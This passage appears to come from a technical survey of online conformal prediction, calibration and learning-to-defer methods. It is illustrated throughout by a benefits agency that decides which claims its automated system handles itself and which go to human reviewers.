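With two possible answers, half of the random picks are right, so an 8% reviewer error rate corresponds to ν = 16%. If reviewers audited every decision in the three-band example, ACI would settle at deciding about 5,100 claims a month, with a true miss rate of 1.1%. If the reviewers' answers were always correct, it would decide about 7,700, so their errors would send them about 2,600 extra claims a month. The gap changes sign only when the sets are very large, which for the agency would mean that the system decides fewer than 10% of claims.

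If the agency knows the noise rate $h$, it can correct for it. Xi and colleagues adjust the loss so that its average matches the loss under correct answers. For a set with one answer, a reported miss counts as $(1-h)/(1-2h)$ and a reported hit as $-h/(1-2h)$, which are 1.095 and −0.095 when $h$ is 8%. The coverage gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 15% noise and a 90% coverage target, ordinary ACI missed the target by 8.4 percentage points and averaged 171 labels per set. The corrected version was within 0.2 points of the target and averaged 13 labels.

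The correction assumes that reviewers' errors are unrelated to the system's, which is doubtful when both read the same incomplete file. Suppose reviewers overlook half of the system's errors and never dispute a correct decision. ACI would then count only half the misses and settle at a true miss rate of 10%.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow any pattern of false reports. Let $F$ be the number of hits reported as misses and $M$ the number of misses reported as hits. Their bound on the coverage gap adds two terms to the usual one:

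$$\frac{|F-M|}{T}+\frac{\max\{\alpha M,\,(1-\alpha)F\}}{T}.$$

The first term measures how far the two kinds of false report fail to cancel out. The second arises because false reports can push the cut-off far outside the range of possible scores. In a test with 100 image categories, the sets grew until they contained nearly all the labels.

Wang and colleagues propose two repairs. The first ignores reports when the set is full or empty, because a full set always contains the correct answer and an empty set never does. This removes the second term. The second repair also outputs full and empty sets on purpose in some test rounds, counts how often the reports are false, and corrects later reports accordingly. With 50 test rounds, it brought coverage close to the 90% target, while the first repair alone left coverage too high.

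If the agency uses reviewers' answers to identify misses, it gets the first repair automatically, because a set with both answers contains whatever the reviewer says. For the same reason, the test rounds wouldn't reveal any errors. The agency would have to slip in claims whose right answers it already knows and count how many the reviewers get wrong.

### When there are too few reviewers

In the earlier example, a new law that raised the system's error rate to 25% forced the agency to escalate at least 2,105 claims a month. If the team can review only 1,500, the agency has three options:

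- It can have the system decide the remaining claims and accept a selective risk of at least 11.8%.
- It can let claims wait. The backlog grows by at least 605 a month, and after six months it amounts to more than two months of the team's work.
- It can stop taking some claims. With 1,500 reviews, it can handle at most 7,125 claims a month within its promise, so at least 2,875 people get no decision.

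ACI doesn't account for the size of the team. If the agency overrides ACI and has the system decide whenever the queue is full, the system can miss even when the level is below zero, so the theorem no longer applies.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) take the length of the review queue into account. In their model, a system decides whether to keep or remove each new post on a social platform and whether to send it to human reviewers. Their rule, BACID, estimates the expected harm from leaving a post unreviewed. It sends the post for review only if that harm, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers then take the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how long such posts take to review.

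A fixed threshold can't adjust in this way, so it overloads reviewers in busy periods and underuses them in quiet ones. If there are $k$ types of post and a post can stay relevant for up to $\ell$ periods, BACID's average regret against a benchmark with the same capacity limits is of order $\sqrt{k\ell}$. The average regret of using only the AI or only people can grow in proportion to $\ell$.

A version that learns as it goes also sends reviewers some posts because their labels would improve later decisions, even if the posts themselves matter little. But both versions assume that reviewers are always right. BACID minimises harm instead of holding an error rate fixed, so at the agency it would let the system decide more of the doubtful claims itself whenever the queue grew.

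### Feedback that arrives late

The right answer to a claim may emerge only after an appeal or a long investigation, and the agency may be able to follow only a few such cases at a time. Wang and Simeone (2026) study this problem in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. In their setting, each outcome arrives after a delay of up to $d$ cases, and the operator can track at most $K$ pending cases. If nobody is tracking a case when its outcome arrives, the outcome is lost.

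The simplest version of their method works as follows:

1. If the set is full or empty, the method records a hit or a miss immediately, without tracking the case.
2. Otherwise, it selects the case for tracking with probability $p$, and tracks it if a slot is free.
3. When a tracked outcome arrives, the method updates the cut-off as usual but multiplies the change by $1/p$, to make up for the cases it didn't select.

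For misfit scores between 0 and $B$ and a step size η, the expected miss rate after $T$ cases differs from α by at most

$$\frac{B}{\eta T}+\frac{K+1}{pT}+e^{-K(x-1-\ln x)},\qquad x=\frac{pd}{K}\le 1.$$

A higher $p$ brings in more outcomes, which reduces the middle term, but it also fills the slots more often, which increases the last term. With the best choice of $p$, the gap shrinks like $(d/T)^{K/(K+1)}$. About $\ln(T/d)$ slots are enough to match the rate achieved with unlimited tracking, up to constants.

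Suppose outcomes arrive up to 1,000 claims later, which is two or three working days at the agency. After a million claims, the last two terms add up to about 15 percentage points with one slot and 0.8 with seven. With unlimited tracking, the corresponding figure is 0.1.

But with seven slots, the best $p$ is about 0.12%, so each outcome counts about 860 times. With ACI's step size of 0.005, one reported miss would raise the cut-off by about 4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system would escalate more than 12,000 claims before the cut-off came back into range. A step size of 0.0001 avoids this but adds one percentage point to the bound.

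Wang and Simeone tested the method with simulated delays on four tasks. In one, a model marked tumours in medical images, and the target was to miss 10% of tumour pixels. Outcomes arrived 32 images later on average. A simple rule that tracked only the most recent images needed at least 8 slots to reach the target, and with one slot it missed nearly everything. The new method moved towards the target even with one slot, and reached it faster with more. On question answering, the simple rule needed 16 slots.

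A more refined version uses the distribution of delays to decide how long to track each case, and produced smaller sets of answers when delays were independent. When long delays came in clusters in an image-classification test, its risk rose to almost twice the target, while the simplest version's risk stayed close to the target. The simplest version is therefore a better choice for an agency whose appeals pile up at certain times of year. In either version, a set containing every possible answer counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't cover reviewers' mistakes.

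### Learning which cases to give to whom

Learning to defer trains a rule that either answers a case itself or passes it to one of several experts. The rule treats each expert as an extra possible answer. The loss is 1 when the rule answers wrongly, and when it passes a case on, the loss reflects the expert's fee and any mistake the expert makes. Unlike a confidence threshold, such a rule can learn that one reviewer is good at disability claims and another at housing claims.

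Standard training methods need many cases that every expert has labelled, and the trained rules need retraining when the team changes. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids this by using prediction sets. If a set contains several answers, the method picks the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. In the paper's tests, it needed up to 91% fewer labels per expert than trained rules. It wouldn't help much at an agency whose cases have only two possible answers, because every escalated set would contain the same two.

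*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change. An oblivious adversary fixes the cases and the experts' availability in advance, but the right answers follow a fixed probability distribution for each case. After each case, the rule receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so at case $t$ it chooses an option at random with probability $\min(1/2, t^{-1/3})$.

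For a fixed set of options, regret against the best fixed deferral rule of the same linear form is of order $T^{2/3}$. It improves to order $\sqrt T$ if in almost every case one option is clearly best. Both results also assume that minimising the training loss leads to the right decisions and that some rule of this form minimises it on every case.

Like other regret bounds, these don't limit the error rate itself. If the best fixed rule errs 10% of the time, the online rule may too. Regret here also combines errors with fees. In the main experiment of Dang and colleagues, consulting an expert costs 0.09 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. With an expert who errs 8% of the time, the average cost is 0.16, so the rule answers by itself whenever its own chance of error is below 16%. That may make economic sense, but it could push the error rate above a promised 5%.

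The random choices are also a problem, because they include answers as well as experts. With two possible answers and one reviewer, the agency would be granting or refusing about 3% of claims at random after 10,000 claims. It could restrict the random choices to reviewers, but it would then have to prove a new bound.

The experiment used 100,000 news stories on four topics and three simulated experts, each of whom knew two topics at a time. As the experts' knowledge and availability changed, the method kept finding experts who answered correctly. However, the experiment used a different step-size rule from the theorem. The simulated experts also guessed at random outside their topics, whereas real reviewers may make the same mistakes as the system.

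## Forecasting the chance of error against any sequence

The benefits agency could forecast the chance that the system's answer to a claim is wrong and escalate the claim if that chance is too high, rather than moving a threshold after each miss. At the costs used earlier ($500 for a wrong decision and an average of $60 for an escalation), the cut-off is 12%. If the cost of a review changes, the agency can keep the same forecasts and change only the cut-off.

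The forecasts must be calibrated for this to work. If the system errs on 20% of the claims for which it forecast a 5% chance of error, it will decide many claims that it should have escalated. A forecaster can keep the gap between forecast and actual error rates small in the long run on any sequence of claims, but it has to randomise, and it needs more claims than you might expect.

### The calibration game

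Theorists study this problem as a game of $T$ rounds between a forecaster and an adversary. In each round, the forecaster picks a probability $p_t$. At the same time, the adversary picks an outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Both then see what the other chose. For each forecast value $p$, let $n(p)$ be the number of rounds in which the forecaster used it, and let $m(p)$ be the number of those rounds with an error. The *calibration error* is

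$$\sum_p \bigl|\,m(p) - p\,n(p)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose the agency forecasts a 5% chance of error for each of 6,000 claims and 20% for each of another 4,000. It then expects 300 errors in the first group and 800 in the second. If the actual numbers are 360 and 720, the gaps are 60 and 80. An excess at one forecast value doesn't offset a shortfall at another, so the calibration error is the sum of the gaps, 140, or 1.4 percentage points per claim.

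The forecaster learns every outcome in this game, so the agency would have to audit the claims its system decides as well as review the escalated ones.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

A deterministic forecaster can't stay calibrated against every sequence. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, and the statistician Philip Dawid both showed this in 1985. Belot gives a simple version of the argument in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*. An adversary works out each forecast in advance. If the forecast chance of error is below 50%, the adversary makes the system's answer wrong, and otherwise it makes the answer right. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. Misses at the same forecast value all go in the same direction, so they can't cancel out, and the calibration error after $T$ claims is at least $T/2$, or 5,000 after 10,000 claims.

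Belot proves that, for any deterministic forecaster, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a topologically negligible set, so miscalibration is typical in that sense. But this sense of "typical" has little to do with probability. A forecaster that starts from a probability distribution over sequences and updates it by Bayes' rule will give the sequences on which it is miscalibrated a total probability of zero.

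In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring forecasts and frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the adversary does. The technical report came out in 1991, and several journal editors rejected it, saying the result couldn't be true.

The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts, but it must choose the outcome before it sees the current draw. This is realistic at the agency because a claim's right answer doesn't depend on a number the system draws after the claim arrives.

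The forecaster only needs to choose at random between two neighbouring values. Suppose its possible forecasts are 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For each value, it tracks a gap, which is the number of errors so far when it used that forecast minus the number it predicted. The gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive, so there must be two neighbouring values where the lower one's gap is zero or positive and the upper one's is zero or negative. The forecaster draws one of these two, favouring the one whose gap is closer to zero. A wrong answer makes the gap worse if the forecaster drew the lower value and better if it drew the upper one. A right answer has the opposite effect. With suitable probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the adversary gains very little from either outcome.

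This is awkward for claimants, because whether a person looks at their claim can depend on the random draw. This happens when the two neighbouring values are 10% and 15%, since the agency's 12% cut-off falls between them. A finer scale limits the problem to claims closer to the cut-off.

### Where the exponent two thirds comes from

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that also shows how fast the calibration error can shrink. Suppose the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including any probabilities the adversary uses. Before each claim, it can then work out the true chance of an error and announce it, rounded to the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced values. Its forecasts can differ from the outcomes for two reasons:

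- **Rounding.** Each forecast moves by at most $1/(2m)$, which adds at most $T/(2m)$ to the calibration error.
- **Noise.** The number of errors differs from its expected value by chance. A right-or-wrong outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so for a value used $n$ times the typical difference is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt n$. The sum over all values is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, which gives $\tfrac12\sqrt{mT}$.

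The expected calibration error is therefore at most

$$\frac{T}{2m}+\frac{\sqrt{mT}}{2}.$$

More values reduce the rounding error, but they leave fewer claims at each value, so the total noise increases. With $m=T^{1/3}$, both terms equal $\tfrac12T^{2/3}$, so the bound is $T^{2/3}$.

Real forecasters don't know the adversary's strategy, so Hart uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to remove the assumption that they do. The theorem applies to games with finitely many moves in which both players can randomise. If a player can reach a certain result whenever it knows the opponent's strategy in advance, it also has a single randomised strategy that reaches that result against every opponent strategy. The calibration game qualifies because it has $T$ rounds, $m$ possible forecasts and two possible outcomes.

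For 10,000 claims, the forecaster would use about 22 values, and its expected calibration error would be at most 464. This bound allows an average gap of 4.6 percentage points per claim, which is large compared with a cut-off of 12%. After a million claims, it still allows an average gap of one point.

The proof shows that a good forecasting strategy exists without saying what it is. Explicit methods with the same rate came from other proofs.

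### The sign-preservation game

For more than two decades nobody improved on $T^{2/3}$. In Hart's proof, the forecaster always rounds to the nearest value, and in the worst case all the rounding errors at a value have the same sign. A forecaster that doesn't always round to the nearest value can make some of them cancel. Suppose it has often forecast 10% when the true chance of error was 12%, so that claims given 10% have been wrong more often than forecast. When a claim with a 7% chance of error arrives, the forecaster can announce 10% again to reduce the gap. Announcing 10% for a claim with a 15% chance of error would widen it.

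The sign-preservation game isolates this problem. Qiao and Valiant invented it in 2021, and Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^{2/3} Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, study a version in which players can refill cells. The board is a row of $n$ cells, and each cell stands for a narrow range of probabilities, increasing from left to right. Each round has three steps:

1. The pointer, who plays the adversary's part, picks an empty cell.
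2. The labeler, who plays the forecaster's part, may remove any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right.
3. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the cell.

A plus marks a place where errors have been more frequent than forecast, and a minus marks one where they have been less frequent. The pointer tries to leave as many signs as possible at the end, because each remaining sign represents a gap the forecaster failed to cancel. If the labeler always placed a plus, for example, the pointer could fill the board from left to right and no sign would ever come off.

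Dagan and colleagues found a better strategy for the labeler. The labeler divides the board into halves, divides those again, and so on, and tracks how often the pointer visits each half. When the pointer moves from the left half to the right, the labeler can clear all the minus signs on the left. It can then place more minus signs and fewer plus signs on the right. After $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs remain, for some small positive $\varepsilon$. They prove that this gives a forecaster with a calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

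Conversely, a good strategy for the pointer gives a good strategy for the adversary. Dagan and colleagues use this to prove that no forecaster can guarantee an error of lower order than $T^{0.54389}$, even against an oblivious adversary, so calibration at a rate of $\sqrt T$ is impossible.

Their improvement on $T^{2/3}$ again relied on the minimax theorem, so it didn't provide a practical method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^{2/3-ε}) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) supplied an algorithm. The algorithm estimates the true chance of an error before each round, passes the estimate to the labeler-based forecaster, and corrects for the difference between its estimates and the real outcomes. Its running time is still long, of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, or about $10^{15}$ steps for 10,000 claims, ignoring constants.

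*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^{2/3}* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288, using a simpler strategy for the labeler. It was still the smallest published exponent in early December. At 10,000 claims it lowers the figure only from 464 to 449, again ignoring constants, so the agency has no practical reason to prefer the newer methods.

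### A gentler measure of calibration

Part of the difficulty is that calibration error groups forecasts by their exact value, so it treats almost equal forecasts separately. Suppose half of $T$ claims are errors and the forecaster always forecasts a 50% chance of error. The calibration error is zero. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every claim has its own forecast value, and the calibration error rises to about $T/2$.

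*Smooth calibration error* avoids this by pooling nearby forecasts. It is the largest value of $\sum_t f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ over all functions $f$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than their input. A deterministic forecaster can keep this error to order $\sqrt T$ on any sequence, because Oakes and Dawid's argument no longer applies. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) proved that no forecaster can do better than $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$, with some of the ideas coming from GPT-6 Astra. The best earlier lower bound was of order $T^{1/3}$.

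Fair coin flips aren't enough to prove this. The number of heads in $T$ flips typically differs from $T/2$ by about $\tfrac12\sqrt T$, but a forecaster can offset past gaps by shading its later forecasts slightly away from 50%, which keeps its smooth calibration error far below $\sqrt T$. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* finds that every existing measure it examines rewards forecasts that the forecaster doesn't believe. Ji and Gu's adversary makes gaps harder to offset by raising the chance of an error when past errors have exceeded the forecasts and lowering it when they have fallen short. If the running gap reaches $\sqrt T/3$, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so that the forecaster can't reduce the gap.

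Smooth calibration suits people whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast, but the agency's rule switches abruptly at 12%. Suppose 5,000 claims have a forecast of 11.9% and a true error rate of 24%, while another 5,000 have a forecast of 12.1% and no errors. The smooth calibration error is only about 1, because the two gaps of 605 nearly cancel. Yet the system itself decides every claim in the first group and sends every claim in the second to reviewers. The ordinary calibration error is 1,210, so the problem is visible in that measure.

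### Why an escalation decision needs less

Ordinary calibration error has the opposite fault of counting gaps that make no difference to the agency. If a forecast is 20% and the true error rate is 30%, the agency would escalate the claim at either rate. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore measure how much the person who acts on the forecasts loses because of the gaps.

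Swap regret, discussed earlier for cut-offs, is one way to do this. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, apply it to the actions of anyone who trusts the forecasts. The agency has only two actions, so its swap regret is the amount it would have saved by escalating all the claims its system decided, plus the amount it would have saved by letting the system decide all the claims it escalated. If either change would have lost money, it counts as zero.

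Take the cost of a wrong decision as 1, so that an escalation costs $\kappa=0.12$. The system decides the claims in a set $D$, where $p_t\le\kappa$, and escalates those in a set $E$, where $p_t>\kappa$. The two possible savings are

$$\sum_{t\in D}(y_t-\kappa)\;\le\;\sum_{t\in D}(y_t-p_t)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\sum_{t\in E}(\kappa-y_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t\in E}(p_t-y_t).$$

If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, outcomes and forecasts have the same total at every forecast value. Both right-hand sides are then zero, so the agency has no swap regret. The same reasoning works for any set of actions and costs. Conversely, if no decision-maker of any kind would have swap regret, the forecasts must be calibrated (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*).

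An agency with one known cut-off needs much less than calibration. Its swap regret depends on only two totals, one for decided claims and one for escalated claims, and gaps within each total can cancel. Hart's argument therefore gives a much tighter bound. A forecaster who knows the true chance of an error only has to report which side of the cut-off it is on, so there is no rounding error. Noise in the two totals adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{2T}$, or 71 after 10,000 claims. By the minimax theorem, some randomised rule keeps expected swap regret within this bound against any adversary.

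A swap regret of 71 amounts to about $35,000. If the agency knew only that its calibration error was at most 464, it would have to allow for a regret of up to $232,000. For comparison, in the earlier three-band example, the agency pays $330,000 in total when it decides the top two bands and escalates the third.

### One forecast for every cut-off

The agency may not want to fix its cut-off in advance, and a supplier may want to sell the same forecasts to many agencies. Roth and Shi noticed that the forecasts leading to any one action always form an interval, such as everything up to 12%. Their forecaster is therefore designed to match the total of the forecasts to the total of the outcomes on every interval at once. With 100 forecast values there are 5,050 intervals, but an existing algorithm can control the mismatch on all of them, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of their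 number. For a decision with $k$ actions, total swap regret is of order $k\sqrt{T\ln T}$.

Hu and Wu remove the dependence on $k$ and get $\sqrt T\ln T$ for all decisions simultaneously. An example shows why this is possible even when the calibration error is large. Suppose the forecaster uses 100 values, one percentage point apart, each for 100 claims, and every value is off by 10 points. The calibration error is 1,000. But a 10-point error can change the agency's decision only if the forecast is within 10 points of the cut-off, as about 20 of the values are. The closer the true rate is to the cut-off, the smaller the loss from a wrong choice. The total swap regret is therefore at most about 100.

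Neither method can do better than order $\sqrt T$, because fair coin flips already cause that much regret. Without constants and logarithms, the figures at 10,000 claims are 464 for calibration and 100 for swap regret, but the logarithms matter at this scale, as the table shows.

| Guarantee | Formula | 10,000 claims | 1,000,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, minimax proof | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 |
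| Calibration error, smallest known exponent | $T^{0.66294}$ | 449 | 9,500 |
| Calibration error, lower bound | $T^{0.54389}$ | 150 | 1,834 |
| Swap regret, any decision with two actions | $2\sqrt{T\ln T}$ | 607 | 7,434 |
| Swap regret, every decision | $\sqrt T\ln T$ | 921 | 13,816 |
| Swap regret, one known cut-off | $\tfrac12\sqrt{2T}$ | 71 | 707 |

Only the minimax proof and the bound for one known cut-off include their constants. If constants are ignored, the guarantee for two actions falls below $T^{2/3}$ at about 100,000 claims, and the guarantee for every decision only at about 24 million. An agency that knows its costs should therefore use a forecaster designed for its own cut-off. If it applies one cut-off to small claims and another to large ones, it needs the totals to match within each kind of claim, which none of these guarantees ensures.

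The case for swap regret is stronger when a forecast consists of several numbers. For a customer message that could belong to any of three teams, the forecaster must give two probabilities, and the third follows from them. The classical calibration bound then worsens to order $T^{3/4}$, or 1,000 after 10,000 messages. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, achieve swap regret of order $\sqrt{kT\ln T}$ with a polynomial-time algorithm. With $k = 4$ actions (one for each team and one for escalating), that is 607, ignoring constants. They divide the forecasts that lead to each action into triangles and control the gap on every possible triangle.

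*Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that, with enough options, the number of rounds needed for a small average calibration error grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. In contrast, for a known number of actions, the swap regret bound of Rivkin and colleagues grows only in proportion to the number of probabilities in the forecast, although the algorithm takes much longer to run.

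### Checking a forecaster from its records

The agency can measure its swap regret for one cut-off directly, by adding up the costs of decided and escalated claims. Checking that the forecasts suit every possible decision is harder. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, no two forecasts are equal, so someone looking back can replace each one with the outcome that followed it. The forecaster then appears to have an average regret of at least 1/9, however large the sample.

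Rounding the forecasts before acting on them solves this, because each rounded value then applies to many claims. With about $T^{1/3}$ values for $T$ claims, a perfect forecaster's apparent calibration error is of order $T^{-1/3}$, or around five percentage points for 10,000 claims. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a softer way of grouping forecasts, which brings this sampling error close to the smallest possible. In either case, the decision-maker has to act on the rounded forecast, not the original.

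### Turning forecasts into an error-rate promise

The agency could also base the cut-off on its promise about selective risk, rather than on cost, by setting it at the target, α = 5%. Every decided claim then has a forecast of at most 5%, so if the system decides $N$ claims, the forecasts add up to at most $0.05N$. Errors can exceed this total only by the gap between outcomes and forecasts on the decided claims. With the rule for one known cut-off, the expected excess over 10,000 claims is at most 71 errors. If the system decides 6,000 of them, that adds up to about 1.2 percentage points, for a selective risk of up to about 6.2%.

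Like the online abstention method ExAUL, this rule has a weaker guarantee when the system decides fewer claims (71 extra errors in 500 decisions would add 14 percentage points to the error rate), and it escalates more claims than the guarantee requires. It also needs the outcomes of escalated claims, which ExAUL does not.

### Calibrated forecasts that don't help

The rule can also meet its guarantee by escalating every claim. The system would get 12% of all claims wrong, so with a cut-off of 5% the agency would lose money by letting it decide them all. Escalating every claim therefore has no swap regret. This is the result when the rule uses the calibrated forecaster from earlier that reports 12% for every claim.

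This weakness arises because the game gives the forecaster no information about the claims. The winning strategies use only past forecasts and outcomes. A guarantee of calibration or low swap regret is therefore no evidence that a forecaster can tell a doubtful claim from a safe one.

Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that forecasters should be judged by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the error rate among claims given that forecast. The refinement term is the average variance of outcomes among claims with the same forecast, which is low when the forecaster has sorted the claims well. Statisticians also call this sorting ability sharpness or resolution.

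The table compares three forecasters for the three-band example. The first reports the average for every claim. The second sorts the claims into the right bands but is overconfident, and the third gives each band its true error rate. The costs assume the 12% cut-off.

| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% for every claim | 0 | 0.106 | 0.106 | $600,000 |
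| 1%, 4% and 10% by band | 0.013 | 0.091 | 0.104 | $600,000 |
| 2%, 10% and 30% by band | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | $330,000 |

The overconfident forecaster's forecasts contain useful information, but they are all below the cut-off, so the system decides every claim. Replacing them with forecasts from a calibration algorithm that ignores the files could lose this information. Foster and Hart show how to correct the forecasts while preserving how they sort the claims. Whenever the original forecast is 10%, the corrected one is the error rate so far among claims with that original forecast. The corrected forecast soon settles near 30%, and the agency starts escalating those claims.

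This correction is deterministic and works on any sequence. In the long run, it lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part of the original forecasts' score. For a band with $n$ claims, using the running average instead of the final one adds at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ to the total squared error, or about $\ln n+1$. With three bands and 10,000 claims, that is at most 0.003 per claim, compared with a gain of 0.013. The corrected forecasts may not be perfectly calibrated. A second version guarantees that they are, but it has to randomise.

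Alternatively, the agency can extend its regret guarantee to include comparisons with rules that use the model's confidence score, such as "decide the top two bands and escalate the third". Swap regret compares the agency's rule only with alternatives that treat all decided claims alike and all escalated claims alike. To add the score-based comparisons, the agency can track decided and escalated claims separately in each band, which gives six totals instead of two. Hart's argument then bounds the expected regret by $\tfrac12\sqrt{6T}$, or 122 after 10,000 claims. If the claims follow the three-band example, the agency's expected cost is at most about $391,000, compared with $600,000 for the forecaster that always reports 12%.

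More bands allow a comparison with finer rules, but each one adds noise. With 100 bands, the bound on regret rises to 707, or about $354,000. That is more than the $270,000 the agency could save by sorting its claims perfectly into the original three bands.

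## Extending the guarantee to groups of cases

Suppose 1% of the claims that the benefits agency's system decides come from seasonal workers, and it gets 40% of those wrong. Those errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the system errs on 4.6% of its other decisions, its selective risk is just under 5%, so the agency keeps its promise despite the high error rate for seasonal workers.

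A guarantee that averages over all claims can't rule out failure within a small group. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online Multivalid Learning* that a method can have 95% coverage and still miss every member of a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

If the groups don't overlap, the agency can run a separate copy of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) for each one. With a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.05, the number of misses in a group is always less than 5% of its claims plus two, so a group of 100 claims has at most 6 misses.

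But a seasonal worker may also be over 60 and live in a rural district, and three copies of ACI would give three different prediction sets for the same claim. Using the largest is safe, but it escalates more claims than the target requires. Running a copy for every combination of groups also works when there are few combinations, but ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024, which leaves about ten claims a month for each. Other methods produce a single forecast or prediction set that must meet the guarantee for every group the claimant belongs to.

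### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* is calibration within each of many named groups of cases at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for data from a fixed distribution. In the online version, a group is a function $g(x,v)$ of the case $x$ and the forecast $v$. It equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, though fractions are also allowed. With $p_t$ as the forecast and $y_t$ as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the group's error is

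$$\mathrm{Err}(g)=\sum_v\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v} g(x_t,v)\,(y_t-v)\Bigr|.$$

The multicalibration error is the largest $\mathrm{Err}(g)$ among the groups on the list. For the group that contains every claim, $\mathrm{Err}(g)$ is the ordinary calibration error.

Suppose the agency forecasts a 10% chance of error for each of 1,000 claims, and the system gets 100 of them wrong. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But if 200 of the claims come from seasonal workers and account for 60 of the errors, that group's calibration error is 40, because a 10% forecast implies only 20 errors. With a cut-off of 12%, the system decides all 1,000 claims. The 60 wrong decisions on seasonal workers' claims cost $30,000, while escalating all 200 of their claims would have cost $12,000.

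The claims the system acts on are also a group. If the system acts whenever the forecast is at most 12%, membership depends only on the forecast value $v$. The group's error is the sum of the gaps at forecast values up to 12%, and the ordinary calibration error already includes those gaps. An agency with calibrated forecasts therefore doesn't need to list "cases acted on" as a separate group. Likewise, multicalibration for seasonal workers covers the seasonal workers' claims that the system decides. This reasoning fails if the decision to act depends on anything besides the forecast, such as the length of the review queue.

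### An online algorithm

Gupta and colleagues extend the minimax argument for ordinary calibration to groups. They define a single number that is large whenever any group has a large calibration gap at any forecast value, then use the argument to show that some randomised forecaster can keep this number from growing much.

Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, give an efficient algorithm of this kind. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, starting with a single bin, and each forecast is the midpoint of a bin. For every pair of a bin and a group, it keeps weights for two possible faults, forecasts that have been too low and forecasts that have been too high. Each claim then goes through five steps:

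1. The algorithm looks up the claim's groups and adds up their weights in each bin.
2. It chooses a probability for each bin so that, after an allowance for the bin's width, the weighted total of the gaps won't grow on average, whether the system's answer is right or wrong. These are only two conditions, so a small linear programme can find the probabilities.
3. It draws a bin and forecasts its midpoint.
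4. When the outcome arrives, it shifts weight towards the faults that got worse.
5. It splits a bin in half once it has used the bin often enough.

If seasonal workers' claims have gone wrong more often than forecast at 10%, the next such claim will tend to get a higher forecast.

A bin of width $w$ splits after about $L/w^2$ uses, where $L=\ln(eT|G|)$ for $T$ claims and $|G|$ groups. By then, the rounding error from the bin's width is about as large as the noise in the outcomes, so narrower bins become worthwhile. With 20 groups and 10,000 claims, the first bin splits after 14 claims, while a bin an eighth as wide needs about 845.

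In the worst case, the multicalibration error is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm does better on easy sequences because it creates fewer bins. For example, if there are no groups and the true error rate changes only when a new law takes effect, the multicalibration error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$, where $J$ is the number of periods with a constant rate. With four new laws in a million claims, $J = 5$ and the error is about 2,200 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With groups, the improvement depends on how well a simple score can predict the error rate, and on whether the listed groups can express that score's cut-offs.

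### Coverage within every group

The counterpart for prediction sets is *multivalid coverage*, which requires the right coverage in every group, both overall and for every narrow range of cut-offs. The condition on cut-offs rules out the schedule of full and empty sets.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) achieve this in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* with an algorithm called MVP. For each group and each range of cut-offs, MVP tracks whether coverage has been above or below the target. When a claim arrives, it combines the records of the claim's groups, giving the most weight to coverage gaps that are large for the number of claims behind them. If coverage has been too high in every range, it uses the lowest possible cut-off, and if too low in every range, the highest. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring ranges, one with coverage too high and the other too low,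 and randomly picks a cut-off either at their border or just below it. These two cut-offs are almost equal, so the choice rarely changes the claimant's prediction set. It mainly determines which range's record the outcome will count towards.

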